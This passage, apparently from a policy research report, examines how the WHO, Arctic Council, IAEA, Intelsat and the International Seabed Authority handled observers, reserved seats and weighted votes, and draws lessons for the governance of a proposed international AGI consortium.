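Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and has not done so since.

Under WHO's *Rules of Procedure*, members get at least 60 days' notice of a regular session. For outsiders, the rules provide only that the Director-General "may invite" three kinds: states that have applied to join, territories with an application for associate membership, and states that have signed the constitution but not accepted it. Taiwan did not obviously fit any of these, but it attended each year as "Chinese Taipei" after relations with Beijing improved, according to South China Morning Post's *Why Taiwan cares so much about getting an invitation*. Its last invitation arrived two weeks before the 2016 session, according to Taipei Times (2020).

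By 2017 Taiwan had elected a president whom Beijing disliked, and that year it received no invitation. Taipei Times (2017) reported that eleven of WHO's 194 members tried to put permanent observer status for Taiwan on the agenda, but the Assembly rejected the proposal without a vote. A WHO spokesman later said the earlier invitations had depended on a "cross-strait understanding", according to Taipei Times (2019).

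WHO's principal legal officer gave two further reasons in 2020: the UN and WHO had recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative in the early 1970s, and an invitation needed the members' support. *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly* (Chen, 2020) answers that the same resolutions and rules were in force from 2009 to 2016, when the Director-General invited Taiwan without asking the members. This is a good answer to WHO's legal argument, but it also shows how weak Taiwan's position had always been, because the invitation depended on the Director-General's discretion.

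Taiwan perhaps lost less in substance than the dispute suggests. Even in the years it attended, it had "very limited access" to WHO's technical briefings and activities, according to the World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' associations. But its journalists also lost their accreditation, as the Committee to Protect Journalists complained in *World Health Organization blocks Taiwanese outlets* (2018).

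An observer in a consortium could lose its place in the same way. If the project's director chose whom to invite, a quarrel between India and the United States might end India's attendance without a vote.

### What observers achieve

Most research on observer states counts what they do, which is easier than finding out what they change. Several such studies cover the Arctic Council. Ivanova (2026), in *Actor participation in the Arctic Council, 1998–2025*, compiled attendance at 171 meetings. Formal status matters less for attendance than one might expect. China had been coming to meetings of senior officials since 2007 and Japan since 2009, though both became observers only in 2013. Where lists of participants were missing, Ivanova relied on minutes, which name only those who spoke and so can miss observers, who often stay silent. Using earlier attendance data, Knecht (2017), in *Exploring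 Different Levels of Stakeholder Activity in International Institutions*, found large differences in how far observers used their right to join working groups.

Chater sorted the activities that observers described in their 2016, 2018 and 2020 reports into six categories, and an assistant recoded 15 of the reports with 84 per cent agreement. In the 2020 reports, 35 observers described giving informal help such as hosting conferences, 28 described giving data or other input to a project, and nine described leading one. Poland, South Korea and Britain were the only states to have led a project in any of the three years.

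Chater found no observer pushing ideas at odds with a member's priorities, and he interprets this as peaceful cooperation. He may be right, but observers write their reports for the governments that decide whether they may stay, so they have good reason to leave disagreements out. Fear of losing their place could also explain why they disagree so little. His earlier article, *Explaining Non-Arctic States in the Arctic Council* (Chater, 2016), called observers "weak actors".

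Research on campaign groups offers some evidence that outsiders can have influence. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) draws on a survey of more than 400 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at the UN, its environment programme and three regional bodies. It argues that NGOs gain influence because officials give them access in exchange for information that the officials cannot easily collect themselves. Officials know that the information may be slanted but accept some bias because it saves them work. The results supported this account at the UN and its environment programme, and partly at the regional bodies. Money, networks and public campaigns explained influence less well. However, the study measured influence through survey answers, and its findings about NGOs may not apply to governments.

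The same trade seems to occur between states. Ivanova describes how Singapore, newly admitted to the Arctic Council, asked to attend a meeting in November 2013 to share what it had learned from an oil spill, and the working group agreed. This gave Singapore influence through expertise, but none of these studies shows an observer state influencing outcomes, in the sense of getting members to decide something they would otherwise have rejected.

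Malaysia could offer consortium members information they would want about what its data centres were running, so they would probably listen to its delegates. Lesotho has no data-centre industry and might struggle even to attend. The Arctic Council makes observers pay their own costs, and one of them, an Indigenous rights group, reported in 2020 that a lack of funding had kept it from meetings. Several small states could share one delegation, or the consortium could pay for their travel.

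### Which broken promises an observer could detect

An observer could also check whether the consortium was keeping its promises. Under Forethought's plan, some promises would be much easier to check than others.

| Promise or rule | What an observer would need to see | Would security rules close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members receive a share of the profits | Audited accounts and the calculation of each share | Mostly not |
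| Non-members can buy access to some models | Prices, and a list of refusals with reasons | No |
| A state keeps its good standing unless it breaks the conditions | The accusation, the evidence and the votes | Partly, if the evidence comes from spies |
| Members need approval to train above the limit | Each approval, and the computation used in each run | Partly: totals could be open, but not methods |
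| Nobody uses the project's AI to violate a non-member's sovereignty | Records of what the models do for armies and intelligence agencies | Almost entirely |

For most of its work, an observer would need documents more than a seat at the meeting. Suppose the approvals list two training runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year, but the accounts show payments for enough computing power for five. An observer with both documents could ask about the difference, and the members would have to explain it. The explanation might be innocent, since running models for customers also takes a lot of computing power.

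The promise about sovereignty matters most to a state that fears attack, but observer status would give that state almost no way to check it. No army will show Kenya its operational records. Vetted inspectors might see more than Kenya's delegates, but probably not those records.

The problem with good standing is easier to avoid. CERN normally classes papers on its relations with other states as confidential. If a consortium copied this rule, Kenya could not see the papers on whether Kenya had broken the limit.

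### Three clauses that would make the status worth having

The treaty would need at least three clauses to make observer status more than a courtesy.

The first is a right to documents. Observers would receive every paper on the training limit, good standing and payments when the members do, which at CERN is normally 14 days before a meeting. If the consortium withheld a paper for security reasons, it would have to disclose the paper's title and the reason for withholding it, and an independent reviewer with clearance could overrule the decision. Without a reviewer, the members could mark anything embarrassing as secret. Observers would also need permission to publish what they found in the open papers. The Arctic Council forbids participants from commenting publicly on agenda items while a meeting is in session, and a consortium might be tempted to extend that ban.

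The second is a right to speak before major decisions. The chair could not refuse it, and the members could not vote on the limit or on a state's good standing until the observers had spoken. In an emergency the members could act first if they heard the observers within, say, 30 days and then voted again. The members would have to hear objections while they could still act on them, though they wouldn't have to change their minds.

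The third clause would allow removal only by a stated procedure. The treaty would say that the consortium "shall" invite observers, where WHO's rule says "may". It would list the grounds for removal and require written charges, a hearing and a two-thirds vote. CERN's quick suspension of Russia suggests that a vote need not cause a dangerous delay. The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could not expel an observer alone, but the nine founders together could. They could also delete all three clauses, because two-thirds of the votes can amend Forethought's treaty.

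## The IAEA Board: seats by designation and by election

The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. In 1962 its Board of Governors gave Ghana and Tunisia every right of a member except the vote, because no African state had won a recent election to the Board. Some governors called this "second-class membership", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of how states negotiated the Board's composition. In 1963 an amendment guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three elected seats with votes.

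Governments still disagree about whether reserved seats give weaker states a real say in decisions. Since 2015 Iran has complained that a few technologically advanced states have "quasi-permanent membership" of the Board. The United States and Britain have defended the Board's authority.

### How Article VI fills 35 seats

Article VI of the IAEA Statute fills 13 seats by designation and 22 by election. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, which includes producing materials such as uranium. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member in that region, which in practice adds three states.

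The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22 governors for two-year terms. Twenty of these seats belong to particular regions. One of the remaining two goes to a state from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other goes to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. An elected member cannot stand again immediately, but the Board can designate the same states every year.

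| Region | Guaranteed elected seats | Designated members in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0 | United States, Canada |
| Latin America | 5 | Brazil |
| Western Europe | 4 | Britain, France, Italy, West Germany |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Soviet Union |
| Africa | 4 | South Africa |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | India |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | Australia |
| Far East | 1 | Japan |

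China became the thirteenth designated member in 1984. The designated list changes very little. All ten states that held seats as the most advanced in the world or their region in 1957 held them again in 1973.

Each governor has one vote, so the United States has under 3 per cent of the votes, compared with 52 per cent in Forethought's plan. Honduras also has one vote. It was one of 11 states the General Conference elected to the Board in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*.

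Most Board decisions need a simple majority of those voting. The Statute requires a two-thirds majority for the budget and lets the Board require one for other matters. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, lists two such matters, choosing the Director General and reconsidering rejected amendments.

If all 35 governors vote, 18 can pass an ordinary decision and 12 can block a budget. Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia have at least 14 seats between them. If their governors voted together, they could block a budget but might need four more votes to pass an ordinary decision.

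These votes can matter a great deal to the country concerned. In June 2024, according to Kommersant, the Board demanded that Iran explain traces of uranium at two undeclared sites. An AGI consortium would face similar decisions about whether a country had secretly broken the training limit.

### What India won in 1956

The negotiations began in 1954 among eight states: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. In August 1955 the United States sent a draft to 84 governments, and 40 of them commented. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India then joined the talks, and the 12 states met in Washington from February 1956.

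The draft proposed a Board of 16, with ten designated seats for the main suppliers of nuclear materials and technical help, and six elected seats. Burma worried that a few countries would have a monopoly. Belgium, then one of the main uranium producers, replied that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without their contributions. India warned that a Board dominated by industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age.

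India proposed eight regions, and the negotiators adopted them after renaming two. The final rule gave each region at least one designated member. As the most advanced state in South Asia, India therefore got a designated seat on the first Board, and it still had one in 1963 and 1973.

The negotiators also raised the number of elected seats to ten, on a Board of 23. The other 13 seats were designated. Many participants had wanted elected seats to be the majority, which didn't happen until 1973. The bargain was excellent for India but less so for weaker states, which had to compete for the elected seats. In Africa and the Middle East, then a single region, the designated seat went to South Africa.

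States that joined the negotiations late had less success. At the wider conference in autumn 1956, Liberia tried to make Africa and the Middle East separate regions. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria tried to guarantee two elected seats for the combined region. Both amendments failed. According to South Africa, the 12 states had agreed to defend their compromise against changes. This supports Adan's argument that a small group can set terms that outsiders later struggle to change.

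Some governments believed they had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get a second elected seat anyway. Morocco stood for it in 1957 and lost. The General Conference elected no African state in 1961 or 1962, even though the Statute required "due regard to equitable representation". After the 1963 amendment wrote the region's number of seats into the Statute, the three elected seats went to Congo, Iran and Morocco. A consortium that wanted to guarantee seats for Africa would need to write the number into its treaty.

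### South Africa loses the African seat

South Africa had a strong claim to the designated seat under the technical test. It produced uranium and was planning two nuclear power plants. The General Conference nevertheless asked the Board to reconsider the designation in 1976, as the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) records. The Conference argued in its resolution that the apartheid government could not represent Africa and that South Africa had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. It did not claim that another African state was more advanced.

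In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa. Elected governors outnumbered designated ones by 22 to 12, so the leading nuclear states could not protect South Africa by themselves. That September four of them, the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, urged the credentials committee not to judge a government's political character, according to an IAEA report.

Egypt's replacement of South Africa on the Board is the best evidence from the IAEA that equal votes can give weaker states real influence. If votes had been weighted by money or reactors, South Africa would probably have kept its seat. But the Board stretched the designation rule, since Egypt was not Africa's most advanced nuclear state. A majority could stretch it the same way to unseat a government it merely disliked.

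Rejecting a capable state might also make it less willing to cooperate. When the General Conference debated South Africa's participation in 1979, the Director General pointed out that the agency was inspecting the country's only operating reactor and would inspect its two planned power plants, according to the IAEA record. The Conference still rejected the delegation's credentials.

South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid ended. In October 2016 the Board elected it chair for the first time since 1959, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016).

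Latin America's designated seat also suggests that governments don't apply the technical test strictly. Brazil held it in 1957 and 1973, and Argentina in 1963. Each time, the other country had an elected seat. The two were probably taking turns in the designated seat, since the technological lead is less likely to have switched between them twice.

### The enlargement that has never taken effect

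In 1977 African states had 23 per cent of the agency's membership but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. The United States answered that technology and financial support should count alongside geography. Others worried that a larger Board would be inefficient, and the argument lasted 22 years.

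China got its seat much faster. When it joined the agency in 1984, the Board agreed unanimously, without discussion, to recommend another designated place. China took the seat that year, although the amendment creating it didn't enter into force until 1990. Pakistan's delegate contrasted this with the modest increase in seats that Africa and Pakistan's own region were still waiting for.

In October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 seats. It would add five designated seats and three elected ones, raising the designated share from 37 to 42 per cent. The regions could gain seats, but most of the new ones would go to their more advanced states.

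Two-thirds of the agency's members must formally accept the amendment before it takes effect. Mayhew reports that by 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed. Only eight of those had come since 2017, about one a year. The number needed had risen by 24 since 2007, or 1.3 a year, because more states had joined the agency. At those rates the amendment will never take effect.

As of September 2026 it was still not in force, and the Board had 35 seats. According to figures Egypt gave in 1983, the Board seated 23 of the agency's 60 members in 1957, or 38 per cent. It now seats 35 of about 180, or 19 per cent.

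Rich states resisted enlargement for decades, but they are not the only cause of the delay since 1999. Many developing states have not accepted the amendment either, and some governments, including Iran's, now want a more fundamental reform. The amendment also requires a list assigning every member to a region. The Board has never adopted such a list, which would need the approval of 90 per cent of those voting in the General Conference.

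### States that belong to no region

A state outside every regional group cannot win an elected seat. IAEA staff cannot put it in a group, and the groups have no duty to accept it. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 such states. Although Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer, it had been trying to join a group for about 30 years.

That year, the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible. Kazakhstan got further in 2025 by announcing that it would stand against the Philippines, which expected to take the Far East's elected seat. After hurried negotiations at the General Conference, Kazakhstan gained provisional admission to the Far East group. The deadline for objections was set before the Board's November meeting, and the admission went through. Kazakhstan can now stand for election, but it was not among the 11 states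 elected in September 2026. Mayhew counts 12 states still without a group that month.

Israel's case shows why geography may not settle who should represent whom. When states first assigned Israel to a group with its Arab neighbours, its delegate protested that an Arab governor would never represent its interests, according to JTA's *Israel Protests Naming of Egyptian to Atomic Energy Organization*. In 1998 the Arab members opposed including Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group without a comprehensive peace. The 1999 amendment partly met their objection by requiring any affected region to agree before a state could change groups. This would protect a group's existing members, but it could also keep a newcomer out permanently.

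### Reserving seats in a consortium

An AGI consortium could adapt the IAEA rule by reserving a seat for the most AI-capable state in each region without a founder. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal cover four of the IAEA's eight regions: North America, Western Europe, the Far East, and South East Asia and the Pacific. The seats for the other four might go to Brazil, South Africa, India and Russia, though including Russia would be awkward for the founders.

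With one vote each, the nine founders could still reach a two-thirds majority on a board of 13. If a fifth reserved seat were added, that majority would require ten of 14 votes, and the five outsiders could block a decision together. If votes still depended on equity, however, these states could hold seats and have almost no effect on the result.

The consortium would also have to define "most AI-capable". The leading country might differ depending on whether the consortium counted chips, researchers or published models. For example, India might lead its region by number of programmers, while the United Arab Emirates might do better on computing power per person. An IAEA working group considered six ways of dividing seats in 1988, including population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor would work. By 1997 another group had found fair support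 for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them.

Kenya would probably never qualify for a seat awarded for capability, so it would need the board to have elected seats too, with a limit on immediate re-election so that the same few countries didn't keep them. Even then, the governor for Africa would have no duty to vote as Kenya wished.

The comparison is weakest where the consortium would build and own AGI. The IAEA mainly inspects nuclear activities and helps countries use nuclear technology. Its Statute also allows it to hold nuclear materials and run facilities, and it owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, but members decide which materials to offer it. The United States could lose a Board vote and still keep its own reactors and weapons. If it lost a vote in a consortium, the United States might be unable to use a model it had spent billions of dollars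 to build. Its acceptance of an equal vote in 1956 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept one over AGI.

A separate agency for checking the training limit would be a closer match to the IAEA. Its board could decide whether Kenya had broken the limit, with each governor casting one vote, without deciding how the consortium built or sold its models. The founders might find this easier to accept, since outsiders would have a vote on the rule that binds outsiders but no control over the founders' investment.

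An AGI consortium would still differ from the IAEA in its membership. The IAEA was open to nearly all states from the start, so countries without Board seats could elect governors and put pressure on the Board through the General Conference, as they did over South Africa. States outside an AGI consortium would have no such conference. The treaty could assign every state to a region on the day the treaty took effect, and let the states in each region elect their own representative. Otherwise the consortium's founders would choose who spoke for the outsiders, and they might choose as badly as the IAEA's founders did when they gave Africa's designated seat to South Africa.

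## Intelsat: an equal vote in an assembly beside a weighted board

At Intelsat, unlike at the IAEA, the United States had its own investment at stake. Intelsat owned its satellites from its founding in 1964. At the start, the United States paid for most of the system and had most of the votes. Under the 1973 settlement, every member had an equal vote in an Assembly, and the American vote on the Board could not exceed 40 per cent.

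Forethought models its AGI plan on Intelsat, so it matters who brought about this change. If developing states won it, outsiders might reasonably accept a poor first deal and bargain later, but the precedent is much less useful to Kenya if Europe won it.

### Why Washington left out the UN

In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company meant to set up a global satellite system with other countries. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the US government had decided within a month to keep the UN and developing countries out of the first talks. It feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. It also wanted weighted voting, and expected developing countries to insist on one vote each. It worried most about resistance from European governments protecting their cable and radio networks, so it preferred to deal with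 them directly. It thought developing countries would accept American terms later.

Yet developing countries were a large part of the reason for building the system. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) lists service to poorer countries among its basic objectives, and the US government hoped to reach them before the Soviet Union did. Without Intelsat, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network mainly for the profitable traffic between America and Europe. Developing countries were the intended customers, but they had no part in writing the terms.

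The Europeans did better because they negotiated as a group. COMSAT wanted to negotiate with them one at a time, but in March 1964 they wrote that they were "determined to negotiate in common". Washington gave in, though it brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

According to a telegram in the US State Department's records, Soviet officials objected at a meeting in Geneva that June that Intelsat's committee could impose harsh terms on countries that did not yet have the money to join. Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser, answered that such terms would violate both the agreements and American law. The final text still let the committee set the financial conditions for countries that joined later.

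### The interim rules

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective signatories, none of them a developing country. Each had a quota that determined its payments and its votes. The United States had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75.

Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 per cent, probably by transposing the digits of 61.0, the figure that makes the 19 quotas add up to exactly 100. The difference matters because newcomers could receive combined original quotas of up to 17 per cent, and the founders' quotas would all shrink in proportion to make room. At that limit, the United States would keep 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent (Forethought puts the floor at 50.5). Starting from 60.1, it would have fallen to 49.9 and lost its majority.

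The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic, so a country with few telephones got few votes. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American share.

The governing committee tried to act unanimously and usually did. When it couldn't, the rules depended on the decision:

| Decision | Votes needed beyond the American share | Who could supply them at the start |
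|---|---|---|
| Most matters | None | Nobody else needed to agree |
| Fourteen major matters, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite | 12.5 points | A group including at least one European member |
| Type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches for the first system, after 60 days without agreement | 8.5 points | Canada, Australia and Japan, which had exactly 8.5 |

The United States could not meet alone, since a quorum also required members with another 8.5 points. But no combination could outvote it.

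Newcomers could never have outvoted the United States, but they could have helped it win votes without European support. At the 17 per cent ceiling, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only about 7.1 points between them, so they could no longer have supplied the 8.5 by themselves, but newcomers could have made up the difference. If enough newcomers were represented on the committee, they could even have supplied the full 12.5 points without any European votes.

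Getting a seat on the committee was hard for a small country. A seat required a quota of 1.5 per cent, though countries could combine their quotas to reach it. From 1966 the committee admitted small countries to Intelsat with a quota of 0.05 per cent, regardless of their traffic, so 30 of them would have had to combine their quotas to share one seat.

Joining was cheap, however. A 0.05 per cent share of the planned $200 million cost was $100,000. Pakistan and Nigeria joined in 1965, and the list of parties in the UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) also came to include Cameroon, Ghana and Indonesia. The Soviet warning about harsh entry terms seems to have been wrong about the price, but the newcomers had very little say.

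### The promise to renegotiate

The founders agreed to replace the interim rules with "definitive arrangements" and wrote some of the terms into the 1964 treaty. The new arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. They also had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help set general policy. The committee had to report on the options by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The founders aimed for the new treaty to take effect in January 1970.

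COMSAT News (1969) attributed the interim arrangements to rapid technical change, which made it impossible to foresee everything in 1964. Bargaining was another reason. The State Department thought American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. It expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the final structure in exchange for letting COMSAT run the system in the meantime, and the two sides made that trade.

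Delay favoured the United States, because the interim treaty remained in force until the new one replaced it. The new treaty needed acceptance by two-thirds of the states in the interim arrangement, and those states had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could block the new treaty indefinitely.

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. By then Intelsat had about 69 members. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, the American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled that the members wanted a more international organisation. Non-members also came, and Richardson (1969), in *Welcoming Remarks*, greeted observers from other countries on behalf of the State Department.

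Developing states now had some influence over the agenda. The INTELSAT Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) names a working group that reorganised the programme for the talks on structure and voting. Four of its seven members were Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria. The others were Britain, Switzerland and the United States.

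A second session in early 1970 made more progress after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. A working group spent the rest of the year drafting, and delegates agreed the text in May 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. By then the interim rules had lasted eight and a half years, long enough for Intelsat to choose its type of satellite and achieve global coverage.

### What an equal vote could decide

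The treaty, which the United Nations published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), divided power among three bodies. Governments sat in the Assembly. The signatories that invested in the system were either governments or the telecommunications bodies they chose. They had a separate Meeting and elected or appointed representatives to the Board.

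| Body | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | One per state | Approve treaty amendments, expel a state, confirm the Director General |
| Meeting of Signatories | One per signatory | Adopt general rules on charges, capacity and ground stations after a Board recommendation |
| Board of Governors | Weighted by use, with a 40 per cent cap | Build and run the satellites, approve budgets and contracts, set charges |

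The Assembly of Parties and the Meeting of Signatories decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The treaty gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting, though Forethought describes votes there as weighted by use.

The Assembly had less control over the system than its title of "principal organ" suggests. On general policy and long-term objectives, it could only express views and make recommendations. If Kenya thought the next satellite should serve East Africa, it could try to persuade the Assembly, but the Board would decide what to build. The Board had to consider the Assembly's recommendations and report its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

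The Assembly had much more power over membership. It could expel a member that broke its obligations if, after hearing the member's case, two-thirds of the states voting agreed. The largest investor's vote counted no more than Kenya's. Members could also take legal disputes with Intelsat to arbitration. A state in Forethought's consortium would have neither protection if the founders decided it was no longer in good standing.

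Each signatory had an equal vote in the Meeting of Signatories, and more than a third of those voting could stop the Meeting from adopting general rules on charges that the Board recommended. Developing states could therefore block a rule that treated them badly, though they couldn't force the Board to propose a better one.

### How small states got onto the Board

The Board was to have about 20 members, each a signatory or group of signatories with a share above an annual minimum. Any five signatories from the same ITU region could also claim a seat, even if their combined share fell below the minimum. The treaty allowed up to five of these seats, with no more than two per region. Five countries with shares of 0.05 per cent each could now have a governor, whereas the interim rules would have required 30 such countries.

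The 40 per cent cap also helped them. If a governor's share exceeded the cap, the excess went in equal parts to all the other governors. Suppose the United States had 52 per cent, as in Forethought's plan, on a board of 25. The extra 12 points would give each of the other 24 governors half a point. A group that had contributed 0.25 per cent would end up with 0.75 per cent of the votes. Even five such groups together would have under 4 per cent.

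The Board could pass a substantive decision with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors regardless of their votes. The second route took away the American veto. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but on a board of 25, any 22 governors could use the second to pass a decision it opposed.

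To block both routes, Washington needed the support of three other governors, who did not have to represent large countries. A governor for five small African states could be as useful to it as the British governor. This gave small states some bargaining power, but only when the United States wanted to block a decision. Small states could not pass a decision without the support of much larger investors.

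Amending the treaty required a much larger coalition. After the Assembly approved a change, two-thirds of the member states could bring it into force if they also held two-thirds of the investment, or 85 per cent could do so regardless of investment. Nearly all the member states together could therefore change the treaty against American wishes, which no coalition can do in Forethought's plan.

### How much of this did developing states win?

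Europe deserves most of the credit for the promise to renegotiate, which the founders made in 1964, before any developing state had a vote. The treaty also phased out COMSAT's management over six years, which answered Europe's main worry that the United States would monopolise the system indefinitely. Europe probably had the most to gain from the looser rules on separate satellites, since it hoped to build its own.

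The equal votes and the regional seats look more like concessions to developing states, because large investors didn't need them. But American officials had conceived the Assembly as a forum for small members with no voice on the governing committee. Washington could offer them an equal vote there while giving up little, as long as the Board kept control of satellites and money.

American dependence on other countries helped both groups. Intelsat could not carry calls to Nigeria without a ground station there, and Nigeria had to build it or let someone else do so. The United States also needed an international conference, where each country had one vote, to reserve radio frequencies for satellites. Developing states as a group could have spoiled the plan for a global system. A single small country had a much weaker threat, because refusing a ground station would mainly deprive its own people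 of the service.

An Intelsat member planning its own separate international satellite system had to consult the Assembly, which would recommend for or against it. The US State Department read the treaty to mean that a proposal failed without a two-thirds majority in its favour, so just over a third of the states voting could produce a negative finding on a European satellite. Others thought that a negative finding also needed a two-thirds majority.

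The finding was only a recommendation, but it mattered because Europe still depended on American rockets and the United States had given Europe assurances about how it would respond to such a finding. Developing states might have had real influence over Europe because the United States had tied its own conduct to their vote. They had no similar influence over the United States.

Developing states probably did more to shape the form of representation than to bring about the loss of American control. Their numbers made it difficult to build a global organisation without conceding something to them. But Europe had the money and a plausible future in space, and the United States still had to consent to the final treaty.

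### Service, prices and privatisation

Developing states gained more from using the system than from voting in it. The government-backed system used satellites that stay above the same point on the equator, which allowed simpler and cheaper ground stations than those AT&T had been developing. It reached every inhabited continent in 1969. More than two dozen developing countries, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Mali and Niger, became parties to the definitive treaty between 1973 and 1980.

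The treaty also required the same charge for everyone who bought the same type of service, including users from non-member countries. Forethought's draft does not guarantee non-members equal pricing. Users outside Intelsat could also send complaints to the Meeting of Signatories through the Board.

Equal charges became especially valuable to developing countries when Intelsat faced competition. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables competed for the busiest routes in rich countries, so Intelsat had to lower its prices there. Because it could not charge different prices for the same service, developing countries paid less too. According to Forethought, their prices would otherwise have been much higher.

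The same competition weakened rich countries' support for Intelsat by giving them alternatives. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill in poor countries. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in America if it did not privatise. Privatisation needed the Assembly's agreement, and developing states had enough votes there to refuse it, but refusing would not have kept rich customers or their money in the organisation. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

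Member states kept their equal votes in ITSO, the remaining treaty organisation, but it no longer ran the satellites. ITSO oversees the company's public service obligations, including global coverage and non-discriminatory access. In 2012 its Assembly decided that these obligations were as important as they had been in 2001 and still needed a mechanism to protect them. By 2019 ITSO was negotiating with the company. A poor country could still raise a complaint, but its government had lost its share in the satellites and any say over the Board that ran them.

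The Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971 and gave each member one vote, but it stayed tiny beside Intelsat. For most developing states, a small vote in Intelsat, which carried the world's calls, was worth more than an equal vote in Intersputnik.

### An interim treaty for AGI

Intelsat's history supports the idea of starting with a few countries and renegotiating later. The founders named the countries that could join and set a date for the renegotiation conference. At that conference, the United States gave up its formal veto on the Board. Forethought's AGI treaty also promises definitive arrangements but does not specify who would negotiate them.

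The precedent does less to explain why the leading state would keep such a promise. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An AGI project might widen the American lead, which would give Washington less reason each year to share control. Forethought acknowledges this possibility. The consortium could also reach customers in Kenya over the internet, without anything like the ground station Intelsat needed.

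Eight and a half years of interim control might be harmless for satellites but not for AGI. Intelsat's members could build a separate system after consulting the Assembly, even if the Assembly advised against it, and could leave with three months' notice. A country that left an AGI consortium would still have to obey the training limit, and would have little to bargain with once the founders had AGI.

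Cheap entry would help, but even a 0.05 per cent share of a $200 billion AGI project would cost $100 million, a thousand times the 1964 price before allowing for inflation. The founders could give each poor state such a share and a vote in an assembly without giving it access to the model weights.

The founders could also write the treaty so that delay would reduce their own power. It could cap the American vote at 40 per cent on a fixed date, whether or not the definitive talks had finished, and require the assembly's approval for any change to the training limit from that date. The limit would stay in force, so no country could start a dangerous training run because the negotiations had failed. The date would have to come before AGI, while the founders still needed other governments' help to enforce the limit.

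## The International Seabed Authority: votes granted in 1982 and diluted in 1994

At Intelsat, developing states got an equal vote in an Assembly that mostly made recommendations. They won much more in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which set up the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the deep seabed. The Authority's "supreme organ" was an Assembly with one vote per state. The United States and several of its allies refused to join on those terms, and in 1994 developing states accepted weaker ones.

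Without the 1994 deal, the Authority would have had almost no rich members. But developing states gave up much of their voting power in the deal, and the United States still never joined, so it can be seen as either a rescue or a bad trade. The US government is now preparing to license seabed mining under its own law.

### Why developing states wanted control

The Authority governs minerals on and under the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Mining companies mostly want polymetallic nodules, which contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt.

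In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating this seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly agreed in 1970, and the principle went into the Convention. No state may claim any part of the area. The International Seabed Authority holds the rights to the minerals on behalf of mankind as a whole and must share the benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing states. The Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) sets out the Convention's terms alongside the 1994 changes.

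Only companies from a few rich countries had any prospect of reaching nodules several kilometres down. If the rule was first come, first served, they would take the best sites long before poor countries could compete. Countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zambia and Zaire, worried that cheap nodules would push down the price of their exports. A share of the profits would have partly addressed the first concern, but protecting export prices required a say over how much anyone mined.

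### The 1982 rules

The Assembly was to set general policy by a two-thirds majority, and a Council of 36 states was to turn that policy into specific decisions and supervise the miners. The Council's five groups have changed little since 1982, and the International Seabed Authority's *The Council* lists the members of each.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
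| B | 4 | The largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
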